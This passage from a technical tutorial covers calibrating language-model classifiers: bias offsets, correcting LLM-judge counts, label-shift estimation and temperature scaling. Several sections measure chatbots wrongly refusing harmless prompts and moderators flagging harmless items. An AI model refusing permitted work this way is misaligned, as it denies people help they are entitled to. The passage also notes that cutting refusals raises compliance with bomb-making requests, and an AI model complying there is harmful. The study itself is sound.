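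The poor result for mutual information is weak evidence against Holtzman and colleagues' original method. Guo and Yuan subtracted the score for the same input without examples, whereas the original method subtracts the score for a generic phrase. Guo and Yuan's version can therefore remove useful information about the input along with the bias.

In a further test with four labels, batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed conditions, while contextual calibration repaired only 49. Contextual calibration estimates the model's bias from its response to a content-free prompt, and this estimate now had to be right for four label words at once.

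### Why a score near 50% is ambiguous

A model that always answers "positive" scores 50% on a balanced two-class test, the same as random guessing on average. That score doesn't show whether an offset would help. Suppose model A gives every good review log-odds of 5 for "positive" and every bad one 3. Model B gives half of the good reviews 5 and half 3, and does the same with the bad ones. Both models always answer "positive" and score 50%. Batch calibration subtracts the mean log-odds, 4, from each review's log-odds. Model A then gets every review right, while model B gives both labels equally often but is still right only half the time.

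Balanced predictions are weak evidence of a repair, because subtracting the mean would also balance random noise. Better evidence for batch calibration is that it restored accuracy in 36 of the 45 conditions, and to at least 89% in 25 of those 36. In the other nine, as with model B, the corrected log-odds contained no information about an input's class. None of the other corrections worked in eight of these nine either. The ninth involved the ancient/modern pair, whose results had varied between versions of the experiment.

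The models may still have been able to judge the inputs, since all five could sort film reviews when the labels were "strong" and "weak". If an offset balances the answers without making them more accurate, the developer should try other label words before concluding that the model can't do the task.

The paper on *RBCorr* (2026), another correction for biased answers, recommends a similar diagnosis. If removing the bias raises accuracy, the bias was hiding ability the model already had; otherwise, something else limits performance. A correction estimated from 100 items reduced bias on all the models and datasets tested, and accuracy rose or held steady.

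Collapse can be even harder to see with other common measures than with accuracy. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, asked models to find faults in computer logs, half of which were faulty. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of faults found. If a model always raises the alarm, half its alarms are right and it finds every fault, so its F1 is 0.67. Without examples, Mistral-Small, an open model, raised the alarm on at least 98% of the logs in three of the four datasets. Its F1 on those three was between 0.67 and 0.72, although its accuracy was barely above 50%. Reporting how often the model gives each label reveals the problem without further testing.

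### Correcting a diffusion model as it writes

Guo and Yuan's repairs apply to scores from a single run of the network, but a diffusion model revises its answer over several rounds. Guo and Yuan therefore also added the contextual-calibration offset to the two label logits before each round. This repaired only 4 of 96 conditions. Some of the 96 had never collapsed, so the success rate among those that had was higher than 4%.

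Two of the four repairs were only partial. iLLaDA still answered "easy" 77% of the time on easy/hard, and its share of "safe" answers on safe/unsafe rose from zero to 26% at best. In the other two repairs, both on positive/negative, the share of "positive" answers fell from 89% to 51% for LLaDA-Base and from 90% to 50% for LLaDA-Instruct. The offset also did some damage. It cut LLaDA-Base's "safe" answers from 60% to 23% in one healthy condition, and in another condition the share of the model's answers that matched neither label rose from 1% to 23%.

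The rounds can create a bias that the first scores don't contain. On true/false, LLaDA-Instruct's single-run scores picked the right label 65% to 94% of the time, depending on the number of examples, but its generated answers were "true" 69% to 99% of the time. An offset estimated from single-run scores cannot account for this later drift. The experiment also used the weaker of the two main offsets, so it doesn't show how well batch calibration would work inside the loop.

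### When the true classes are unbalanced

Batch calibration makes the average log-odds zero, which pushes the answers towards an even split. That suits a test with equal classes but can cause many errors in ordinary use, where one class may be much rarer. Suppose 10 of 100 messages are unsafe and have log-odds of 2 in favour of "unsafe". Of the 90 safe ones, 45 have log-odds of −1 and 45 have −3. The model classifies all 100 correctly. The mean is −1.6, so batch calibration adds 1.6 to every message's log-odds. The 45 safe messages at −1 move to 0.6, so the model now flags half of the safe messages as unsafe.

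Zhou and colleagues themselves report losses that may have this cause. With the larger PaLM 2-L, batch calibration lowered accuracy on two tests of whether sentences mean the same thing, from 73.2% to 70.4% on MRPC and from 82.6% to 79.6% on QQP. In both datasets, one class is roughly twice as common as the other.

Zhou and colleagues reduce the risk by using labelled examples. They multiply the average by a strength γ before subtracting it, and choose the γ that gives the best accuracy on 128 labelled examples per class. A γ of zero means no correction, which would be the right choice for the 100 messages. With PaLM 2-S, tuning γ raised accuracy on MRPC from 68.6% to 74.3%, though the average gain over 13 tasks was only one percentage point.

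Batch calibration doesn't always produce balance either. Patel and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt style, and called a combination one-sided if the model flagged more than 85% or fewer than 15% of logs. There were 11 one-sided combinations without correction, 10 after contextual calibration and 12 after batch calibration. A few extreme scores could leave a combination one-sided after batch calibration. If 90 logs have log-odds of 1 and 10 have −19, the mean is −1, and subtracting it leaves the same 90 logs positive.

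Adding three similar past logs and their correct labels to each prompt worked better. None of the eight combinations with this prompt style was one-sided at first, but contextual calibration made two of them one-sided. The retrieved logs gave the model information about each case, which a fixed offset can't do.

### Labels of several tokens

Many labels are longer than one token. A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long labels tend to score lower than short ones. The usual remedy is to take the nth root of the product for a label of n tokens, but this favours labels with predictable endings. Suppose "Sports" has a probability of 10%, and "Business & Finance" begins with a 5% token, followed by tokens at 80% and 99%. The product for "Business & Finance" is 4%, but its cube root is 34%, so it now scores higher than "Sports" only because "& Finance" is easy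 to predict after "Business".

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, combine the root with contextual calibration. Their normalised contextual calibration divides the adjusted probability by the same quantity for a content-free input:

score(y) = p(y | x, C)^(1/n) / p(y | "N/A", C)^(1/n)

If the model gives "Business & Finance" 30% and "Sports" 5% after "N/A", their scores are 1.1 and 2, so the method picks "Sports". In tests with five models on eight datasets, it scored 6.9 to 8.8 points higher in F1 than the next best method, averaged over classes and datasets. Contextual calibration without the root did very badly because it divided by the tiny baseline probabilities of long labels, and so picked those labels almost every time. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions with 77 labels, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.1 with plain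 contextual calibration and 59.5 with the normalised version.

For most of the models, the normalised version did worse than no correction on AG News and SST-5, two datasets with only four or five labels. The five examples in the prompt already covered every label in these datasets, so there was less bias to remove. The method also fixed none of the 15 collapsed conditions on which Guo and Yuan tried it. It needs a fixed list of labels, so it cannot be used for open-ended replies.

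### Biases that change with each prompt

A single offset per prompt is enough while the examples stay the same. Many systems retrieve new examples for each input, as Patel and colleagues did, so the bias changes too. Repeating contextual calibration for every prompt would triple the number of model runs.

Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, estimate the changing bias from the examples themselves. As the model reads the prompt, it assigns a probability to each example's label before reaching it. The surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability:

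surprise = −log p(label of example j | example j, earlier examples)

A label's surprise rises as its probability falls, from 0.1 at a probability of 90% to 3 at 5%. In tests on four datasets, a more surprising label shifted the model's later predictions further towards that label. Surprise calibration feeds these values, and similar ones for the other labels, into a small network trained on labelled data. The network outputs an adjustment to add to each label's log-probability. The values come from the run that classifies the input, so the method needs no extra runs once trained.

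Over eight datasets, surprise calibration raised average accuracy from 74.1% to 78.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 77.4% to 81.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Batch calibration, which uses no labelled data, reached 76.5% and 78.8%. A fixed correction fitted to labelled data reached 76.8% and 79.6%, so adapting the correction to each prompt, as surprise calibration does, accounts for at most 1.9 and 1.3 points of the improvement. A developer with labelled data could reasonably try the fixed correction first.

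## Measuring the behaviour and sizing the offset

To size an offset, a developer first has to know how often the behaviour occurs. If a chatbot refuses some harmless requests, for example, the developer has to count the wrongful refusals in a sample of its replies. People read slowly, so many developers use a second language model, an LLM judge, and report the share of replies it flags. If the judge makes mistakes, that share is usually wrong, but a short formula can correct it.

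### Correcting a judge's count

A judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of wrongful refusals that it flags. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of all other replies that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate of wrongful refusals is θ, the share p that the judge flags is the sum of its correct flags and its false alarms:

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

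θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 11.8% of replies and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate of wrongful refusals is then (0.118 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 8%. Of 1,000 replies, 80 are wrongful refusals, and the judge flags 72 of them. It also flags 46 of the other 920, so about four in ten of its flags are false alarms.

The raw count also understates the effect of a fix. If an offset cuts the true rate of wrongful refusals from 8% to 2%, a reduction of three quarters, the share the judge flags falls only from 11.8% to 6.7%, a reduction of less than half.

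Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The switch happens at a true rate of (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), which is one third for the judge above.

### What the correction costs in labels

In practice the developer has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from replies that both people and the judge have labelled. These estimates add uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

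[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where n is the number of replies that only the judge has labelled, m₁ is the number of human-labelled wrongful refusals and m₀ is the number of other human-labelled replies.

With 2,000 judged replies and 100 human labels each for wrongful refusals and other replies, the 95% interval around 8% runs from about 3% to 13%. Most of the variance comes from estimating the specificity, because a one-point error in the false-alarm rate affects the 92% of replies that are not wrongful refusals. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating both error rates roughly from a small pilot, then using those estimates to divide the remaining labels. Their rule would assign about 168 of the 200 labels to other replies and 32 to wrongful refusals, narrowing the interval from ±4.9 points to ±4.1. But wrongful refusals are rare, so finding 32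 at random would take about 400 labels. Searching only the flagged replies would be quicker, but it would miss the refusals that the judge failed to flag and so overestimate the judge's sensitivity.

The developer could also ignore the judge and have people label 200 random replies, which gives a slightly narrower interval of ±3.8 points. Lee and colleagues also found that, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, none of the seven judges they examined would have given a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels to estimate the rate directly. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity has to be right at least 85% of the time to be worth using when the true rate is 50%, and about 94% of the time when the true rate is 8%.

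A judge is therefore most useful when the developer can reuse one set of labels for many measurements. Reusing the labels is valid if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the rate of the behaviour changes. This is the label-shift assumption, with the judge's verdict in place of the input.

Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the labelled replies as in ordinary traffic. It measures that error on the labelled replies and subtracts it from the flagged share. Suppose half of the labelled replies were wrongful refusals, but the judge flagged only 47.5% of the labelled replies, 2.5 points too few. The correction then adds 2.5 points to the 11.8% flagged in ordinary traffic, giving 14.3%. The true rate is 8%, which the Rogan-Gladen estimator still gives.

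However, if the labelled replies are a random sample of the same traffic, prediction-powered inference is the better choice. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that its variance is lower than the Rogan-Gladen estimator's in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also tested both methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The Rogan-Gladen intervals averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which makes them nearly useless, compared with 27 to 30 points for PPI++, a tuned version of prediction-powered inference.

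### Weak judges and silent ones

The Rogan-Gladen intervals were so wide because the judges were weak. The formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad replies equally often. A 2-point error in the flagged share becomes a 2.4-point error in the corrected rate when J is 0.85, and a 10-point error when J is 0.2. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 (J = 0.2) gave Rogan-Gladen intervals roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

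Comparing two models adds another risk, because the judge may be better at grading one of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead by about 10 points.

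A developer who measures a chatbot before and after adding an offset is also comparing two models. The offset may change the wording of refusals as well as their frequency, and a judge that recognises "I can't help with that" may miss a more polite evasion. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with its confidence interval. Even when that difference is close to zero, using shared error rates for both models can mislead. On maths questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but shared error rates still gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were almost exactly level.

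No correction can work if the count is always zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate passed or failed each test conversation. In one batch it failed none of 100 conversations, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects, such as orders that didn't go through after the customer had confirmed them. With p = 0, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is q₀ − 1, which is never positive, so the estimate is zero or less whatever the true rate.

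Part of the cause was that the gate did not use the scores an LLM judge gave each conversation. The gate failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed all 220. Connecting the judge's notes to the gate would have helped more than any statistical correction. Developers can catch this kind of fault early by running replies known to be bad through the whole measuring system and checking that it flags them.

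### The same calculation with many classes

Many behaviours have more than two outcomes. A chatbot might answer fully, answer in part or refuse. Suppose people and a judge have both labelled a set of old replies, with these results:

| Judge's label | Truly full | Truly partial | Truly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| Partial | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Refused | 0% | 10% | 90% |

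This table is a confusion matrix. In a new week, the judge labels 67% of replies full, 22% partial and 11% refused. If the true shares are a, b and c, then

0.67 = 0.9a + 0.2b

0.22 = 0.1a + 0.7b + 0.1c

0.11 = 0.1b + 0.9c

The true shares are 70% full, 20% partial and 10% refused. The judge's shares equal the confusion matrix times the true shares, so multiplying the judge's shares by the inverse of the matrix gives the true ones. With two classes, this calculation is the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

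Black-box shift estimation, the method of Lipton and colleagues, applies this calculation to a classifier's own predictions. It takes the confusion matrix from labelled data in the old population and the predicted shares from unlabelled inputs in the new one. The estimated class shares then give the offsets. The method works even if the classifier is biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as the inputs within each class keep the same distribution, every class in the new population occurred in the old one, and the confusion matrix has an inverse.

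The matrix has no inverse if the classifier can't tell two classes apart. If the judge labelled partial answers and refusals in the same proportions, a week with 20% partial answers and 10% refusals would produce the same labels as a week with the two figures swapped. A matrix close to this state has an inverse, but the inverse magnifies small errors. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error grows with one over the square of the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, much as the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimator grows with one over the square of J.

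The method can also test whether the class shares have changed at all. Under the same three conditions, they have changed if and only if the shares of predicted labels have changed, so the developer can compare the old predictions with the new ones before estimating any offset. If the inputs within a class have changed, the predicted shares can change even when the class shares have not.

### Estimating new class shares from probabilities

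A confusion matrix treats a prediction made with 51% confidence the same as one made with 99%. The procedure of Saerens and colleagues uses the probabilities themselves. It is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for estimating quantities that depend on unseen labels. It needs the model's probabilities p_old(y|x) for a batch of new, unlabelled inputs and the old class shares p_old(y), and it works as follows:

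1. Take the old class shares as the first guess, π(y), at the new ones.
2. For every input, multiply the probability of each class by π(y)/p_old(y), then rescale the results to sum to one.
3. Average the adjusted probabilities over all the inputs. The averages are the new guess π(y).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Step 2 is the prior correction derived earlier from Bayes' rule. Step 3 uses the fact that correct probabilities must average to the true class shares.

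At the clinic, 10% of patients are infected in an ordinary month. In winter, 32% of patients cough, but nobody knows yet how many are infected. The procedure starts from 10%:

| Round | Share assumed | Probability with a cough | Probability without | Average over winter patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.8% | 2.7% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 34.6% | 3.2% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 37.9% | 3.7% | 14.6% |
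| 10 | 19.0% | 48.4% | 5.5% | 19.2% |
| Limit | 20.0% | 50.0% | 5.9% | 20.0% |

The first average is above 10% because more patients cough than before. Each higher guess raises every patient's probability, which raises the next average, until it settles at the true share of 20%.

Formally, the procedure looks for the class shares that make the new inputs most likely. Leaving out a constant, it maximises

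Σ_k log Σ_y π(y) × p_old(y|x_k) / p_old(y)

*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) proves that this function is concave, so it has no false peaks where the search could get stuck. If the loop is slow, a standard optimiser can replace it.

### Why calibration comes first

EM takes the model's probabilities at face value, so wrong probabilities lead to wrong class shares. Suppose two classes, A and B, were equally common in the old population. A model picks the right class 80% of the time but always states a confidence of 90%. In the new population, 80% of cases belong to A, so the model picks A for 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. EM in effect solves

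0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.68

and estimates the share of A at 72.5%. With an honest confidence of 80%, the equation becomes 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.68, and the answer is the correct 80%. This is the same equation as the judge's, with the model's stated confidence in place of measured error rates. An overconfident model makes the shift look smaller than it is. Garg and colleagues analyse a case of this form and show that the error is proportional to the size of the shift and grows with the miscalibration.

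Temperature scaling, which fits one number for all classes, would repair this model, because it is equally overconfident about A and B. It can't generally repair a model that favours one class. Alexandari and colleagues found that after temperature scaling, the average predictions of image classifiers still differed from the true class shares, even on data from the old population. They recommend bias-corrected temperature scaling, which adds an offset b_i for each class:

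p(i) = exp(z_i/T + b_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T + b_j)

The developer fits T and the offsets together on labelled held-out data. When the model's outputs were corrected this way first, EM estimated label shift better than black-box shift estimation and a refinement of that method on images of digits, objects and diseased retinas. Without good calibration, EM often did worse.

Expected calibration error can hide the problem, because it usually checks only the model's top-ranked class. Garg and colleagues prove that EM finds the true shares, given enough data, if the model meets a stricter standard. Among all inputs that receive the same full list of class probabilities, each class must occur as often as its stated probability. The classes must also be distinguishable in the sense that black-box shift estimation requires.

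Garg and colleagues also explain why EM does better than a confusion matrix once the model is calibrated. A confusion matrix is a crude form of calibration, since it replaces every "A" prediction with the true mix of classes among inputs that the model labelled A. This is correct on average but ignores the difference between a confident A and a doubtful one. When they ran EM on probabilities calibrated this way, it did about as well as black-box shift estimation. With finer calibration, EM's mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

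A newer method, from Zhang, Batista and Kanhere's *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), relaxes the calibration requirement. It counts the classes among the model's most confident predictions, then works through the remaining inputs from most to least confident, updating the class shares after each one. It uses only the top class for each input, so the exact probabilities matter less. The method beat EM on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it assumes a fairly accurate classifier whose confident predictions are nearly all correct. That assumption may not hold for a language model with a strong label bias, because its confident predictions may be wrong.

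### When there is no training prior

All these formulas compare new class shares with old ones. For a model with no training prior, such as the one that sorts the bank's messages, the average prediction (its implicit prior) can replace the old shares.

Alexandari and colleagues give a reason to use the model's average prediction as the old share of each class, even when the true shares are known. Suppose a model's predictions average 15% for a class that makes up 10% of the old population. If the developer enters 10% as the old share and runs EM on more data from the same population, the estimate rises to 15% in the first round, which looks like a shift even though the population hasn't changed. The estimate stays at 15% if the developer enters 15% instead. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, with enough data from an unchanged population, EM keeps the old prior only if it equals the model's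 average prediction.

The same idea can improve logit adjustment, which normally uses class frequencies. In *Prior2Posterior*, Bhat, More and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 200 times as many examples as the rarest. The network's average predictions favoured the common classes even more than the training data did. On a balanced test, its accuracy was 43.4% without correction, 48.7% with offsets based on class frequencies and 49.6% with offsets based on its average predictions.

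An implicit prior makes the model's predictions consistent with one another on average, but it doesn't make any individual probability correct. Iqbal and colleagues therefore treat EM with an implicit prior as a method to test, since it isn't guaranteed to find the true class shares.

A test in October 2026 used Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. The test simulated label shift by resampling five test sets to change the class proportions. On HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, Jev's calibration error under shift averaged 0.271. Expectation maximisation (EM) with the implicit prior, which needs no labels, lowered it to 0.254, and bias-corrected temperature scaling fitted on labelled data, followed by EM, lowered it to 0.071.

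The large difference arises because most of the error did not come from the shift. Jev's calibration error on HateXplain was already 0.279 on the original test set. EM can correct for a change in the class mix, but not for errors the model was already making before the shift. It also can't raise a probability of exactly zero, which Jev sometimes assigned to the correct label. EM reduced the error by 2.7 points on the financial sentiment dataset, where calibration was also poor, and had no clear effect on the remaining three datasets.

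Two plausible alternatives did harm. On HateXplain and financial sentiment, starting EM from the true class shares of the training data, instead of the implicit prior, left every untrained model worse calibrated than no correction did. Contextual calibration lowered the untrained models' F1 scores on those two datasets by 8 to 27 points. EM with the implicit prior is therefore the better choice for a developer without labels, though the gain is likely to be small. Collecting some labels may be better, since 100 to 250 were enough on HateXplain to train a small classifier that beat Jev.

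### Changed prompts or changed behaviour

The formula for changed priors gives the wrong offset when a developer wants fewer wrongful refusals on the same prompts.

In the clinic example, the winter offset raises the log-odds of infection by 0.81, and the model's average prediction in winter is then 20%. If the clinic applied the same offset in an ordinary month, the 26% of patients who cough would each get a probability of 50% and the rest 5.9%, for an average of 17.4%. The remaining rise to 20% in winter comes from more patients coughing, which the offset does not affect.

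For the chatbot, suppose the corrected rate of wrongful refusals is 8% of replies to harmless prompts and the developer wants 2%. The difference in log-odds is

log(0.02/0.98) − log(0.08/0.92) = −1.45

so an offset of about −1.5 looks right. But the result depends on how the 8% is spread over the prompts.

One chatbot might have an 8% chance of refusing any harmless prompt. An offset of −1.5 multiplies the odds of refusal by e^(−1.5), or 0.22, which lowers that chance to 1.9%. Another chatbot might have a 99% chance of refusing each prompt in 8% of cases and almost no chance of refusing the rest. The same offset lowers the 99% only to 95.7%, so the overall refusal rate falls only to about 7.7%.

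| Offset on refusal | Every prompt at 8% | 8% of prompts at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| −1.5 | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| −3 | 0.4% | 6.7% |
| −4.5 | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| −6 | 0.02% | 1.6% |

These figures assume that a single random draw decides whether the chatbot refuses, as with the special refusal token that Jain and colleagues trained. If the software always picks the most probable option instead, the first chatbot never refuses, even without an offset. The second refuses the same 8% of prompts until the offset passes −4.6, where a 99% probability of refusal falls to 50%.

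Both chatbots refuse 8% of the time, so telling them apart takes at least two replies per prompt. The first chatbot refuses both times on 0.6% of prompts, and the second on 7.8%. An imperfect judge makes this difference smaller but doesn't remove it. If the judge described earlier makes its mistakes independently, it flags both replies on 1.4% of prompts for the first chatbot and 6.6% for the second.

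A developer who can read the refusal probability for each prompt can calculate the offset directly. Let s_i be the log-odds of refusal on prompt i, in a sample of N harmless prompts. The required offset b solves

(1/N) Σ_i 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i + b))) = target rate

The left side always rises with b, so a computer can find b by trying a value and then raising or lowering it. For a target of 2%, b is −1.45 for the first chatbot and about −5.7 for the second.

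The larger offset also makes the chatbot less likely to refuse harmful prompts. If the second chatbot refuses a request for bomb-making instructions with 99% probability, an offset of −5.7 lowers that to 25%. The developer should therefore calculate the refusal rate on harmful prompts with this offset before using it.

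## Setting confidence and refusal thresholds

An offset changes which answer a model favours. Many systems also act on how confident the model is. For example, the bank's system passes every message below 90% confidence to a human. Such a rule needs calibrated confidence, and the most common way to get it is to fit a temperature.

### Fitting a temperature

The developer runs the model on labelled held-out examples and saves the logits. A computer then searches for the temperature T with the lowest average loss:

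L(T) = −(1/n) Σ_i log p_T(y_i | x_i)

Here y_i is the correct class of example i, and p_T is the softmax of the logits after they are divided by T. The loss is large when the correct class gets a low probability, so confident mistakes add a lot to it.

Suppose a two-class model always gives its chosen class log-odds of 4, or 98% confidence, but is right only 80% of the time. Its average loss is 0.82 at a temperature of 1, 0.50 at 2.9 and 0.57 at 8. The loss is lowest at 2.9, where the model's confidence is 80%, the same as its accuracy.

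Guo and colleagues fitted temperatures to 19 combinations of network and dataset, covering images and text. Most started with a calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10%. The error fell in all but one, a news classifier that started below 1%. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, it fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, matrix scaling, multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds an offset for each class. It raised the 110-layer network's error to 25.5%, probably because about 10,000 numbers had to be fitted to only 5,000 images.

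Overconfidence can grow while accuracy improves. During one stretch of training on CIFAR-100, a network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its average loss on the same images rose. When the network was wrong, it gave the correct class a very low probability.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the loss used to fit the temperature T is a convex function of 1/T, so the search can't get stuck at a merely local minimum. The best temperature is unique if the model makes at least one mistake on the labelled examples. If it makes none, fitting pushes the temperature towards zero and every confidence towards 100%, which is dangerous when the sample is small. One remedy is to rule out temperatures below 1.

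They also prove that raising the temperature always increases a classifier's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Temperature scaling produces the distribution closest to the original among all those with the same entropy. The third result is that, among corrections that multiply the logits by a matrix and add offsets, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes the model's answer. A developer who wants a guarantee against losing accuracy must therefore give up the chance to improve it. Bias-corrected temperature scaling includes offsets, so it can change answers.

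### What changes and what stays the same

Temperature scaling never changes which class scores highest. With two classes, it also keeps cases ranked in the same order of confidence, so a clinic that sends the tenth of its cases with the lowest confidence to a doctor will send the same patients before and after scaling.

With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how cases rank by confidence. Suppose one case has logits of 10, 9 and 0, and another has 2, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the model is 73% confident in the first case and 79% in the second. At a temperature of 2, it is 62% confident in the first and 58% in the second.

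In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether one variable directly causes another, then rescaled two models' saved "yes" and "no" logits. Higher temperatures improved the calibration of Gemma 4 31B, which had been overconfident, but did not correct its wrong answers and hardly changed its AUROC.

Temperature changes behaviour when software draws the answer at random. With two options, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds. An option with a probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which become about 1 to 10, so its probability rises to about 9%. A chatbot that answers 1 in 100 requests for bomb-making instructions would answer about 9 in 100. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, and the 1% option falls to about 0.01%. Developers should therefore measure refusals at the temperature their users will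 have. The effect is harder to predict over many tokens.

### Six models as content moderators

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, about half of them harmful items. Each model answered A to flag an item or B to leave it, and the probabilities of the two letters gave its confidence. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half the items and measured calibration on the other half, then repeated this for 20 random splits.

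| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before (points) | ECE after (points) | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 19% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9 | 3.7 | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4 | 5.1 | 15% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8 | 3.5 | 40% | 10% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5 | 4.8 | 10% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8 | 11.8 | 85% | 8% |

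The calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. The last two columns did not change, because no temperature can move a two-option score across 50%.

Llama still had the largest calibration error after temperature scaling because its error came mostly from a bias towards flagging. Before scaling, its calibration error was 3 points on harmful items and 73 on harmless ones, and a single temperature lowers its confidence on both. An offset against flagging would address the bias directly.

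Part of the bias was toward a particular answer letter. When Hu swapped the letters so that A meant "do not flag", Llama's false alarms on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, fell from 97% to 33%. Its misses rose only from zero to 3%. OLMo seems biased toward B. On a dataset of everyday moral judgements, the swap cut its misses from 80% to 2% but raised its false alarms from 3% to 73%. Contextual and batch calibration are designed to remove this kind of label bias.

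Calibrated probabilities are still useful because they let a developer derive a threshold from the costs of the two mistakes. If p is the probability that an item is harmful, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the moderator should flag every item with a probability above 1/11, or about 9%. A probability of 9% on Gemma's scaled output corresponds to less than one in a million on its original output. A developer who applied the 9% threshold to the original output would flag far fewer items than intended. Temperature scaling therefore changes two-option decisions at any fixed threshold other than 50%.

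Calibration was a poor guide to which models would benefit from human review. OLMo had one of the two lowest calibration errors before scaling. But when Hu removed the least confident half of each model's decisions, as if for a human to check, OLMo's error rate fell only from 32% to 25%, while Gemma's fell from 17% to 8%.

### Confidence after post-training

Post-training turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that models are often reasonably calibrated before this stage, but that training on people's preferences between replies often makes them overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro also report that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can damage calibration.

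Reinforcement learning often rewards a model only for right answers, so a wrong answer given with 100% confidence receives the same reward as one given with 50%. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They asked the model to state its confidence in each reply. On questions chosen to compare training methods fairly, its average stated confidence was 100% when it was right and 98% when it was wrong.

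Some of this overconfidence existed before the training. On HotPotQA, the model's calibration error was 57 points before the training and 56 points after. On six other datasets, it rose from 40 to 46 points.

Luo and colleagues then gave the trained model medical exam questions and looked for a confidence threshold above which at least 75% of its answers would be right. No threshold met this target, and even the answers with 100% confidence were right only 66.6% of the time. The best temperature for these scores was about 47.9, which turns a stated 90% into 51%. The model's confidences had ranged from 50% to 100% (which the calculation has to cap slightly lower), and now ranged from 50% to 62%. Their order didn't change, so there was still no threshold that reached 75%. A temperature this high suggests that the scores contain little information about which answers are right.

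Two other rewards depend on the model's confidence. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) subtracts a penalty from the usual reward, equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%. The model earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right.

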